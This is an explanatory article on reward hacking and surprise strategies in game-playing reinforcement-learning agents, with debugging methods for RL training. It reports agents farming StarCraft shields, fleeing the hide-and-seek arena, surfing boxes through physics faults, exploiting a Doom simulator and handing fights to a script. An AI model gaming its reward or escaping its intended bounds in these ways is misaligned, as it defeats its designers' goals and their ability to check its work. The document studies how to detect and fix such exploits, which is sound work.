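The MA-Trace experiments used the same reward scheme in all 14 StarCraft battles. The enemies had Protoss shields in six of them, but the paper describes shield farming only in the battle between Stalkers and Zealots. This may be because shooting and retreating, the tactic that wins this battle, also creates pauses in which shields can recover. Agents could earn the same reward for repeated damage in the other five battles, but farming may have been harder or more dangerous there.

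In Pokémon Red, the novelty reward worked in the starting room but failed outdoors, where the scenery moved. The Oracle detector was likewise adequate as long as the agent was not hallucinating. A designer who tested either reward only under the conditions where it worked would have had good reason to trust it.

NetHack's score is a weaker example because it is a poor measure of progress towards the amulet in any dungeon, and an agent can score well without ever looking for it. Even so, camping on the early levels is worthwhile only because monsters that the agent can safely kill keep appearing there.

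Some rewards are safer than others across many games. A reward for winning alone would have prevented shield farming in every StarCraft battle, though it might have made learning too slow. The evidence still supports checking each reward in the game where an agent will use it. When a problem appears, designers can often fix it by changing either the reward or the game. Whidden changed the reward, while other researchers changed the game when StarCraft agents left the area where they had control and when hide-and-seek agents ran away across an endless map.

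### Why better agents find some exploits

The hallucinating NetHack agent illustrates well the warning from Krakovna and colleagues that some exploits may be found only by a better algorithm. Agents trained only on the reward for finding the Oracle never discovered the trick, and neither of the established exploration methods that the researchers tried for comparison made meaningful progress on the task. Llama 2's preferences helped the agent survive long enough to meet a yellow mold. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 also produced agents that completed the task much more consistently than the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions did.

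Shield farming also appeared after the agents had become good at the battle. They had to survive against the Zealots before they could control how long the fight lasted.

Other exploits require very little skill. The Pokémon agent found the animated water soon after it first went outdoors, and a better player might have walked past it. In Minecraft, phantom crafting mainly trapped an agent that could not yet progress much further in the game. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent would abandon the trick once it could reach harder goals often enough, because phantom items can't be used to make better ones.

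A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a phantom crafting table earns a certain reward of 1. An attempt to make a real table succeeds half the time and also earns 1. With a real table, the agent has a probability q of going on to make tools worth another 10. If the agent chooses one approach or the other, trying to make a real table is worth

0.5 × (1 + 10q)

This is more than 1 only if q is above 0.1. A beginner that goes on to make the later tools with only one real table in twenty would earn 0.75 on average by trying to make a real table, so it does better with the phantom one. An agent that makes the later tools with half of its real tables would earn 3 on average by trying.

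Whether skill makes exploits more or less likely therefore depends on how hard the exploit is and how much the intended play earns. An easy exploit can trap an unskilled agent, but the agent may abandon it after improving if the intended play earns more. Long and difficult exploits appear only once an agent is skilled enough to carry them out. Even then, the agent may not use them. The agent trained with the reworded instructions, for example, learned to reach the real Oracle and did not rely on hallucination.

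### How common reward hacking is

People remember and publish these stories because they are striking, so a collection of them is poor evidence of how often reward hacking happens. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially cases that might seem unsafe. They also contacted researchers they thought might have a suitable story. The resulting 26 anecdotes come from the work of more than 100 researchers. Some describe excellent play rather than reward hacking, and nobody counted the projects in which nothing unusual happened.

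By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of this behaviour and called it common. They did not say how many projects the examples came from, so the count does not show how often the behaviour occurs.

The number of cases could be much higher than the number published. Researchers often fix a faulty reward, repeat the training and never write about the first attempt. Other exploits may go unnoticed because they look like good play. The CoastRunners boat was easy to spot because it kept catching fire and going the wrong way, but an agent that wasted a little time on each lap might have attracted no attention.

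A few studies do report how many cases they examined:

| Source | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues | 7 of 24 reward designers had caught an agent exploiting a loophole | A small survey that counted designers rather than rewards |
| *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | Shield farming described in 1 of 14 battles, or 1 of the 6 with Protoss enemies | One algorithm and one reward scheme |
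| Pan and colleagues | Larger networks earned less true reward with 5 of 9 proxy rewards | The researchers deliberately wrote flawed rewards |
| Karwowski and colleagues | The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments | Small artificial environments with random rewards |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would not give a meaningful overall rate. The survey comes closest to describing ordinary practice. If its respondents were typical, a designer would have a fair chance of meeting the problem at some point, although most respondents did not report having seen it. The StarCraft result suggests that a reward with a known loophole may still cause no visible trouble in most situations where designers use it.

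The share of projects affected also doesn't show how often a particular agent misbehaves. An agent that learns an unwanted habit in training may repeat it in nearly every game, as the score-trained NetHack agent did with killing its pet.

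## Strategies nobody planned and faults in the game engine

Agents can also surprise their designers when the reward matches or nearly matches the intended goal. In self-play, each side's improvement changes the problem the other side has to solve, and the solution may be a strategy nobody planned. An agent may also win by exploiting a fault in the game engine, the program that runs the game's rules and physics. Both happened when OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek.

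### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put two teams of one to three agents in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, but only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and neither team earned any reward. On each later step, the hiders got +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. No reward depended on touching a box or a ramp.

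Competition made these objects useful, as a rough calculation without discounting shows. Suppose the hiders run, and the seekers see at least one of them on 100 of the 144 steps that count. The hiders' return is 44 − 100 = −56. If they shut themselves in a fort instead, they get 144, and the seekers get −144 however well they chase. A seeker who climbs into the fort after 44 steps raises the seekers' return to 56. The ramps were in the arena from the start, but the seekers could gain nothing by climbing into forts until the hiders had learned to build them.

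The teams developed six strategies in turn:

| Strategy | Team | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building a fort from boxes and walls | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using a ramp to climb into the fort | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | About 110 million |
| "Surfing" to the fort on top of a box | Seekers | About 380 million |
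| Locking every box before building the fort | Hiders | About 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts box surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games. The counts are approximate. Baker and colleagues also report that reaching the fourth strategy took 132 million games, or 34 hours of training, with their default settings.

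Box surfing is possible because the program lets an agent move by applying a force to itself even when it is not touching the ground, and because grabbing a box ties the box to the agent. A seeker could drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and grab it. When the seeker then pushed itself along, the box moved with it. Once the seeker reached the fort, it jumped in.

The first four strategies had not surprised the researchers, who thought locking the ramps would be the last. Box surfing appeared about 270 million games later. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had not known the arena allowed some of the strategies. A team that stopped training after 200 million games would have had no sign that another strategy was coming.

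The rewards did not reliably show these changes. Because one team's gain is the other's loss, a flat reward curve can mean that both teams are improving or that neither is. The hiders' reward even kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues tracked the strategies by counting how many objects the agents locked and measuring how far they moved them.

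The same reward led to different strategies in simpler arenas. Without walls, and with one agent on each team, only two stages appeared, and in some of these arenas the hiders ran away carrying boxes as shields. When each update used a quarter of the usual amount of experience, the agents did not reach the fourth strategy in the games allotted. Someone who knew only the reward could have predicted hiding and chasing, but would have had little basis for predicting the other strategies.

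### Escaping the arena and breaking its physics

The first versions of the arena had no boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and then ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. They say this strategy always won. OpenAI, as summarised by Packt Hub, instead describes the behaviour as rare and says that the hiders carried a box.

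The reward was correct in that the hiders did stay hidden. The researchers had left out the rule that everyone stays in the playground, which children playing the game would take for granted. They fixed this by adding walls to the arena and a penalty of 10 for any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square. If the penalty adds to the usual reward, a penalised hider that is still hidden gets 1 − 10 = −9 for that step, much worse than the −1 for being seen inside the square. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the penalty was a backup in case the agents found a way through the walls.

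In a hide-and-seek game, hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made the physics engine force it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves into the air. Both tricks served the goal that the reward described. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in such cases is a designer's mistaken assumption, here that a wall always stops a ramp, and that designers often make such assumptions without noticing.

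### StarCraft agents that left the fighting to a script

The small StarCraft II battles in which agents farmed enemy shields produced a second exploit, this time in early experiments without reward shaping. Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that the reward curve rose and the researchers thought their agents were learning to fight. When they watched the games, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The program then returned control of the units to StarCraft's scripted AI, which fought competently.

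An example with invented numbers shows why this was attractive. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss −1, and a beginner wins 5% of the battles it fights while the script wins 60%. Fighting then earns 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 on average, and leaving earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Fighting becomes the better choice only when the agent can win more than 60% of battles by itself, but an agent that always leaves gets no practice at fighting.

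Rewarding wins was reasonable, but the researchers also wanted the agents to win by their own play. They changed what happened at the boundary so that the script could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues point out that penalising agents for leaving was another option.

The published benchmark limits the engine's help in other ways. StarCraft units normally fight back on their own when attacked, so Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the agents' units with copies that respond only when an agent orders them to. They also let agents attack only enemies within a fixed range, which restricts the agents' use of a built-in command that moves a unit towards a distant enemy and attacks it.

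### A Doom agent that prevented fireballs

Researchers sometimes train agents in a neural network that simulates the game, because it can run faster than the real game. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber did this with a scene from the shooting game Doom in which the player has to dodge monsters' fireballs. The reward was the number of steps the player survived, up to 2,100.

In "World Models" (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. Then they trained a much smaller network to play inside these predictions. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all. Even when a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way.

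The agent found a move that worked in the simulator but does not exist in the real game. The simulator had learned from random play, so its predictions could be wrong in situations that random play rarely reached, and training rewarded the agent for finding these errors. The agent could also read the simulator's internal memory, which made the errors easier to exploit.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the simulator's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its predictions are, and tested each agent in the real game:

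| Temperature | Average steps survived in the simulation | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agent with the best score in the simulation did no better in the real game than an agent that moved at random, which survived 210 steps. This was partly due to the simulator. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it had no fireballs to learn to dodge. Higher temperatures brought the fireballs back and made the simulator's errors harder to exploit. At 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in training and beat the best published score of 820, although its results varied widely from game to game. At 1.30, the simulation was so difficult that the agent learned less.

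### A scoring bug in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each one and avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play the Atari version for points. They used an *evolution strategy*, which makes many randomly altered copies of a network, plays a game with each, and averages the most successful copies to form the next network.

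One of the resulting agents finished the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the game did not move on to the second level. Instead, the cubes began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million.

The agent could not do this reliably, and 22 of its 30 test games ended with a low score. The best of the three training runs averaged 263,242 points over 30 games, or about 7.9 million in total. Eight games of nearly a million points each would account for almost all of that total, so the average is not typical of either the high-scoring or the low-scoring games. The other two runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points.

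Some Atari players suspected the emulator, the program that imitates the old console on a modern computer. In a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), however, one player remembered meeting the same bug before, and another reported reproducing it on a real console by pausing briefly at the end of the level and then moving along the bottom two rows. If these accounts are right, the fault is in the Atari game itself. In a second thread, started by LS650 (2018), a player suggested that an enemy's position keeps overwriting the countdown that should end the level, but had not tested this explanation.

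Chrabaszcz and colleagues found another trick that did not need the glitch. The agent waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, and the points for killing it earned an extra life to replace the one the agent had lost. The agent repeated this instead of finishing the level, much as the StarCraft agents had farmed shields.

### Surprises that were good play

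AlphaGo's Move 37 was a *shoulder hit* on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line. Even some of AlphaGo's developers were unsure how to interpret Move 37. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's office in London, told Dharna and colleagues that people there discussed what the program's plan might be for the next hour or two.

The move has since become part of Go knowledge. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by self-play. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Leading players now study and use the sequences it developed.

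Diplomacy is a less certain example. Players command the armies and fleets of European powers before the First World War, and in the version called No-Press or Gunboat Diplomacy they are not allowed to talk to one another. Meta's agent Diplodocus learned this version by self-play, with training that kept its style close to human play. It still did things experienced players avoid. When playing Germany, which normally relies on armies, it built mainly fleets early in the game and used them to attack Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak.

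Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that the plan was extremely effective. Most players playing France had a chance to attack but did not, because they saw no threat in a Germany made up of fleets. He thinks experienced players could improve their average results by copying the plan. He does not play the full opening himself, because he dislikes risking a game he might otherwise do well in. An agent that maximises its average return will take that risk whenever doing so raises the average, unless the reward includes a penalty for risk.

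The tournament results are better evidence that Diplodocus plays well in general than that this opening is good. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that one version ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games. The margins of error were too wide to show that it was better than the best human players, but all three experts who reviewed the games chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent. The organisers ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, which may have favoured players who took risks at the start.

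### Telling a discovery from an exploit

Krakovna and colleagues are right that no objective test separates these cases. A designer can still gather evidence by asking whether the behaviour works in the real game, whether the people who wrote the rules would allow it, and whether it still works after a patch.

If an agent trained in a copy of the game, the easiest of these checks is to try its behaviour in the real one. This settled the Doom case, because an agent that survived almost the whole game in the simulation died as quickly in the real game as an agent moving at random. If a game has only one version, it is unclear what this check would involve.

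A game's developers can often judge a behaviour from a recording. In BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, says the blinking of the cubes "certainly doesn't look right". He doubted that the arcade version would behave the same way. But developers may object to a move merely because they had not thought of it. Experts first took Move 37 for an error, though it broke only a convention of good play and no rule of Go. It helps to ask developers which rule the behaviour breaks.

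For the third check, the designer repairs the suspected fault and lets the same agent play again. If its results become much worse, they depended on the fault. The designer can then train a new agent in the repaired game to find out whether the intended behaviour is learnable, since the old agent may never have practised anything except using the fault.

Applied to the cases above, the checks give the following answers, some of which are judgements rather than test results:

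| Behaviour | Does it work in the real game? | Would the rules' authors allow it? | Does it survive a patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Yes | Yes | There is no fault to patch |
| Diplodocus's German fleets | Yes, against the people it met | Yes | There is no fault to patch |
| Running away for ever | There is no other version | No | No |
| Leaving the StarCraft control area | No, because players keep control of their units | No | No |
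| Preventing fireballs in Doom | No | No | No |
| Q\*bert's blinking cubes | Yes on the Atari, according to players | Probably not | Probably not |
| Box surfing | There is no other version | The researchers' own descriptions differ | Probably not |

Checking that a strategy works in the real game is not enough. The Q\*bert bug works in the real Atari game, so a designer who relied on that check alone would call it a discovery. But exploiting the bug is almost no evidence of how well the agent plays the rest of the game, and including those eight scores would make a comparison of training methods misleading.

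Diplodocus's fleet opening uses no fault in the rules, but it depends on France holding back. It might stop working if human players learned to attack at once. Similarly, some agents trained to beat strong Go programs rely on weaknesses that human opponents do not share. Because a legal strategy may work only against certain opponents, a designer should also test it against players who know it is coming.

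### Is box surfing an exploit?

Box surfing is harder to classify, but it appears to be an exploit. A child standing on a box in a real playground could not move it by pushing on their own body, because they would need something else to push against. If the programmers allowed agents to push only while touching the ground, surfing would almost certainly disappear.

Hide-and-seek had no official version with different physics. The program allowed every agent to surf on boxes, and the hiders countered within the game by locking the boxes. Baker and colleagues present surfing as one of their six stages of strategy, but they also list it among the unwanted ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the arena. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing but found it exciting.

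Whether surfing is a fault depends on what the designers wanted from the experiment. If they wanted to know whether competition alone can produce new strategies, surfing is a good result, because the seekers found a way around a defence that had seemed complete. If they wanted agents to learn to use objects in ways that would also work in the physical world, it is a fault, and they should correct the physics and train again. Krakovna and colleagues similarly say that researchers who are only testing a learning algorithm can welcome a loophole as a sign that the algorithm works, but that the same loophole is a problem for anyone who needs the task done as intended.

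In a variant of the game, the hiders found an unexpected strategy that did not depend on faulty physics. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pieces of food around an arena, rewarded the seekers for collecting them and gave the hiders the opposite reward. While the seekers were still unable to move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

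The researchers called the trapping strategy completely surprising, but it broke none of their rules. A ban on touching the seekers before the seekers could move would have stopped it, but that would have been a new rule rather than a repair. The patch check is therefore of little use unless the designer can first name the fault. The strategy was also robust, as the hiders learned it under every version the researchers tried of a penalty that discouraged them from going near the walls. Without the penalty they learned it in half as much training, and when the penalty applied throughout the game they needed twice as much.

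## Tracing a bad result to its cause

An agent may play badly because its reward is wrong, but a bug in the training code, an unsuitable setting or an unlucky random seed can produce the same bad play. Rewriting the reward won't help if the fault is elsewhere, and it adds another change to keep track of. Designers therefore try to narrow down the cause before they fix anything.

### Why ordinary debugging fails

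Programmers usually notice a fault because the program crashes or gives a plainly wrong answer. In reinforcement learning, faults often cause unexpected behaviour without any error message (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed et al., 2024), and the agent may keep improving despite the fault. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent beat amateur teams even though a bug was penalising it for reaching level 25.

The agent also produces its own training data, because the states and rewards it observes depend on its changing policy, as *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) notes. An early lesson can therefore prevent the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct that lesson. In Dota 2, agents early in training had no chance against a powerful creature called Roshan, so by the time they were strong enough to win they would have learned to stay away. Berner and colleagues gave Roshan a random amount of health in each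 training game, from zero up to the full value, so some early attacks succeeded.

Feedback is also slow. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Matthew Rahtz describes starting a run to test a guess, finding the next morning that the agent still fails, trying another guess, and having no solution a week later. His work sped up once he ran fewer experiments and spent more time listing possible explanations. *Conjuring a CodeCraft Mind* (2021) describes an agent for a strategy game whose first task was to move to a certain point. The developer spent three weeks on this without success because they kept stopping runs before the agents had time to learn.

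Faster games shorten the wait for results. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is a rewrite of the survival game Crafter that runs up to 250 times faster. At that speed, play that used to take a day to simulate takes about six minutes.

### Six causes for each symptom

The following table lists three common symptoms and gives an example of how each of six causes could produce them.

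| Cause | The return never rises | The return rises but the agent plays badly | The return rises and then collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fault | The program matches rewards with the wrong moves | The program counts some losses as wins | The program keeps training on old games |
| Unsuitable settings | Updates are too small to have an effect | Discounting makes a distant win almost worthless | Updates are too large |
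| Chance | The agent happens never to meet a reward | The agent settles early on a mediocre strategy | One run becomes unstable |
| Poor exploration | Rewards are too far away to find | The agent keeps to the first reward it found | The agent stops trying alternatives and can't adapt to a new opponent |
| Wrong reward | Every outcome a beginner can reach earns the same | The reward has a loophole | A better agent reaches an event with a faulty penalty |
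| Fault in the game | A necessary action does nothing | The agent exploits a bug | A better agent reaches a stage that doesn't work |

A plot of the return can't show which of the six causes is responsible, and a project may have several at once. *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment* describes a simulated robot arm that jittered and moved close to a cube but never lifted it. The cube was too large for the gripper, and the agent couldn't control the gripper anyway, though a designer might have blamed the reward or poor exploration. The program also penalised the gripper for opening or closing fully. The agent still didn't learn the task after the developer fixed all three problems, so at least one more cause remained.

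### Watching games and separating the rewards

The easiest check is to watch recorded games before trusting the reward curve. This is how researchers discovered that StarCraft agents whose reward was rising were running away instead of fighting. A few recordings can miss a habit, though. If an agent does something strange in 5% of its games, a designer who watches ten random games has a 40% chance of seeing it. Watching sixty games raises the chance to 95%. Once someone has noticed a habit, it is easier to have the program count it than to keep watching for it, as Baker and colleagues did with locked boxes in hide-and-seek.

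The program should also record each reward term separately. Take the racing game with the faulty rule that rewards a gate every time the car passes it. Suppose an agent that used to finish the lap in 60 seconds learns to circle through one gate for the whole 120 seconds:

| Reward term | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | +10 | +30 |
| Finishing | +10 | 0 |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Time | −6 | −12 |
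| Total | 14 | 18 |

The total reward has improved by 4 points, but the separate terms show that the agent now passes three times as many gates and no longer finishes. A designer can see this on the day it happens without watching any races.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues) applies the same idea to predictions. Many algorithms, including PPO, train a *value network* that estimates the return from each state. Because the return is a sum, the network can give one estimate per reward term, and these add up to the usual estimate. With the circling car still on the starting line, the network would predict about 30 points from gates and none from finishing. The record of rewards covers whole games, but these predictions are made for each state, so they can help a designer find when in a game the balance between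 terms changes.

### Counting which rewards the agent can reach

A designer can test for poor exploration by counting how often an agent reaches each reward. Cornelisse (2026) did this in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, using an expanded version of the game that Matthews and colleagues had rewritten. The player gathers materials, makes tools and descends through a dungeon, and the game rewards each of 67 achievements the first time the player completes it in an episode.

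Cornelisse let an untrained network play 1,000 games of up to 10,000 steps. It made a wooden pickaxe easily, placed a stone in about 1% of games and entered the dungeon in about 0.4%. It never reached 53 of the 67 achievements. Changing the rewards for those 53 would hardly affect the first updates, because the agent would almost never receive them. (A count of zero in 1,000 games doesn't prove that something is impossible. An achievement with a probability of 0.3% would still be missing from such a sample about one time in twenty.)

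Designers have to repeat the count as the agent improves, since learning one skill brings others within reach. An agent that can already collect wood, for instance, is much closer to making a table. If a partly trained agent never reaches the next achievement, the problem is probably exploration. If it often gets there but doesn't learn to do so reliably, the code and the settings become more likely causes. Cornelisse's final agent, trained with PPO for 20 billion steps, reached the sixth dungeon level and earned 71% of the maximum return.

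### Tiny games with known answers

In a full game nobody knows what the value network ought to predict, so a designer can't tell whether its output is wrong. Andy Jones (2021), in *Debugging RL, Without the Agonizing Pain*, recommends *probe environments*, games so small that anyone can work out the correct result. Each one adds a single new element:

| Game | Correct result | What a failure points to |
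|---|---|---|
| One possible action, one step, reward always 1 | The predicted value is 1 | Training of the value network |
| The same, but the observation is randomly +1 or −1 and the reward equals it | The predicted value equals the observation | The path from the observation to the network |
| One possible action, two steps, reward of 1 at the end | The predicted value is γ at first, then 1 | Discounting |
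| Two actions, one step, +1 for one action and −1 for the other | The agent chooses the first action | The policy update |
| The same, but the better action depends on the observation | The agent matches its action to the observation | How the policy uses observations |

With γ = 0.9, the value network in the third game should predict 0.9 on the first step. If it predicts 1, the program has probably left out the discount. If it predicts 0, the final reward may not be reaching the earlier step. Either mistake could take weeks to find in a game like Dota 2, but a probe environment exposes it in a short run. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to a software library, comes with ready-made versions of these games for one or several agents, for images or lists of numbers, and for different kinds of action.

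Passing these tests is necessary, but it doesn't prove that the program will work on a larger game. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) opens with a student, Jon, who finds the PPO paper straightforward and soon has a program that can balance a pole on a cart. He then struggles with harder games because the paper leaves out many details they need.

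### Comparing with a trusted program

Around 2020, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compared PPO with its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), in *Implementation Matters in Deep RL*. They found that PPO's better results came mostly from added implementation details that researchers had described as minor or had mentioned only in their code. The limit on probability ratios, supposedly PPO's distinguishing feature, contributed less.

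*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* then listed the details needed to reproduce PPO's published results. Thirteen are general, nine concern Atari games and nine concern continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints. Another five apply to networks with memory, and the last applies to games where the agent makes several choices at once.

One of the Atari details changes the reward. The program replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, which puts games with very different scores on the same scale. A designer who borrows Atari code for another game may not notice this step. Suppose the racing game calculates a reward once per second, and the car passes the ten gates and the finishing line in eleven different seconds. A 60-second lap then earns 11 for those seconds and −49 for the rest, a total of −38. A car that crashes after two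 seconds earns −2. The agent would do best to crash at once, even though the lap earns far more than the crash under the designer's original reward.

Designers can look for such differences by running their own program and a trusted one on the same small game with identical settings. If only the trusted program learns, they can swap parts between the two until they find the one that causes the failure. They also need to note which version of the trusted program they used, because OpenAI rewrote its official PPO code several times in ways that could change its results.

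These findings are several years old but still matter because PPO is still widely used. Vinitsky (2026) argues in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* that researchers have stuck with variants of PPO for a decade because they have no agreed way to show that another algorithm is better.

### Entropy, update size and value error

Three measurements taken during training help to locate a fault. Jones recommends recording them alongside the return.

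*Entropy* measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities over the available actions:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

An agent that chooses between two actions by coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum. The trained corridor agent, which goes left with probability 0.97, has an entropy of about 0.19 bits. Entropy should start near its maximum and fall as the agent learns. If it stays at the maximum, the agent isn't learning to prefer any action, perhaps because it never receives a reward. If it drops almost to zero within the first few updates, the agent has settled on one action before trying the alternatives.

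Designers often give the agent a small bonus for entropy to keep it exploring. In the Dota 2 experiments of Berner and colleagues, a weight of 0.01 for this bonus worked best. Lower weights made exploration harder, and higher weights hurt performance more because they made the agent's actions too random.

The size of a policy update is usually measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares the probabilities before and after:

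KL = Σ p_old ln(p_old / p_new)

If an update moves the probability of "left" from 0.5 to 0.6, the divergence is about 0.02. A move from 0.5 to 0.9 gives about 0.51, which is about 25 times as much. Very large values suggest the updates are too big and may destroy what the agent has learned. Values close to zero mean the policy has almost stopped changing, either because it has settled or because the updates aren't reaching it.

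Value error tells a designer whether the value network predicts returns well. A convenient form is the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for:

explained variance = 1 − Var(return − prediction) / Var(return)

Suppose four states lead to returns of 0, 0, 1 and 1. A network that always predicts 0.5 scores 0, and one that predicts 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 scores 0.84. If the score stays near 0, the advantages that PPO calculates from these predictions are mostly noise.

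A small error in the value network's predictions doesn't always mean the agent is playing well. If an agent never wins and every return is 0, a value network that always predicts 0 makes no error. The average size of the error can also rise while the agent is improving, because an agent that wins some of its games has more varied returns than one that always loses. *No Representation, No Trust* found that a PPO agent's play can collapse regardless of how well its value network is doing.

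These measurements describe the learning process, not the agent's reasons for particular moves. Researchers study those reasons with tools such as saliency maps and probes of the network's internal activity.

### Old and reused data

PPO is designed for batches of games played by roughly the current policy. Large training systems can violate this condition because many machines play games while others update the network. OpenAI measured the effects in small Dota 2 training runs.

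A game could take up to two hours to play. At first, the machines sent their data only when a game ended, and by then the policy could be thousands of small updates ahead. Berner and colleagues report that updates computed from this data were "often useless or destructive". They defined *staleness* as the number of versions between the policy that played and the policy being updated, with a new version after every 32 small updates. A staleness of about eight versions slowed training significantly, although that was a delay of only a few minutes in a project that lasted months. The final system sent data after every 34 seconds of play and aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1.

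Reusing data also hurt training. Using each piece of data two or three times on average could double the training time. In the most extreme run, with an average of about six uses, the agent seemed to level off at a TrueSkill rating below 75, far short of the 100 of OpenAI's hand-scripted player. The reward list was the same in all these runs. A designer who saw only the weakest agent might have rewritten the rewards, when the actual problem was too few machines playing games.

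OpenAI's exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere. PPO programs for smaller games commonly pass over each batch several times and still learn well, so it makes sense to record how old the data is and how often it is reused in each project instead of relying on those thresholds.

### How much of the difference is chance

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves looked as though they came from different algorithms, and the difference was significant on a standard statistical test.

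In an invented example, a designer choosing between two reward functions, A and B, trains five agents with each and measures every agent's win rate over 1,000 games against the same fixed opponent. Win rates are a fairer measure than returns here because the two rewards may use different scales.

| Reward | Win rates, from worst to best | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 48%, 52%, 61%, 64%, 70% | 59% |
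| B | 55%, 58%, 66%, 72%, 79% | 66% |

B appears to be 7 percentage points better. If the choice of reward made no difference, any five of the ten results would have been equally likely to end up under A. Of the 252 ways to choose those five, 72 give a gap of at least 7 points in one direction or the other, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 29% of the time.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +21 points, so B could be slightly worse than A or much better. The experiment also hasn't shown that the rewards are equally good. With this much variation between runs, the designer would need about 30 agents per reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 7 points. Playing more evaluation games would barely help, because the uncertainty comes mostly from differences between agents, and 1,000 games already measure each agent's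 win rate to within about 3 points.

Many people can't do 60 training runs. Clemens Winter writes in *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* that the variation between runs often makes very high statistical significance infeasible. But training only one agent with each reward would be far less reliable. In this example, 7 of the 25 possible pairs would make A look better.

Results vary much more between identical runs in some projects than in others. In four identical small Dota 2 runs, Berner and colleagues found that ratings typically varied by about 2 TrueSkill points, a gap at which the higher-rated agent wins roughly 58% of games. With variation that small, a few runs can reveal a large effect. Even in that project, though, a run with only five heroes did very badly for its first 4,000 versions, and the researchers suspected that run was unstable. Taken at face value, the result would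 have led them to conclude that training with fewer heroes is harder.

Chance can also affect what kind of behaviour a model learns. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small language model 60 times on the same questions in the same order. The model graded its own answers, and the request to do so was worded in two ways across the runs. All 60 models turned out different. Some claimed to have feelings, and others wrote strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls it a toy project, and self-grading probably amplified small early differences, so agents trained on a game with a fixed reward may well vary less.

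### Changing one thing at a time

If a designer changes the reward and the discount factor together and the agent improves, the designer can't tell which change helped. People under pressure are tempted to ignore this. In the last few days before a major Dota 2 tournament in August 2018, OpenAI's team repeatedly adjusted the *learning rate*, which controls how far each update moves the weights, hoping for a sudden improvement. The agent lost both of its games there. Berner and colleagues concluded that human intuition, especially under time pressure, is a poor way to choose such settings.

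The same project includes a good example of a controlled test. After its agent beat the world champions, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch with the final version of the game and the code. As this agent began to use an item called Divine Rapier, its reward and rating fell. The team repeated the experiment with the item banned, and the rating kept rising, which is strong evidence that the item had set off the decline.

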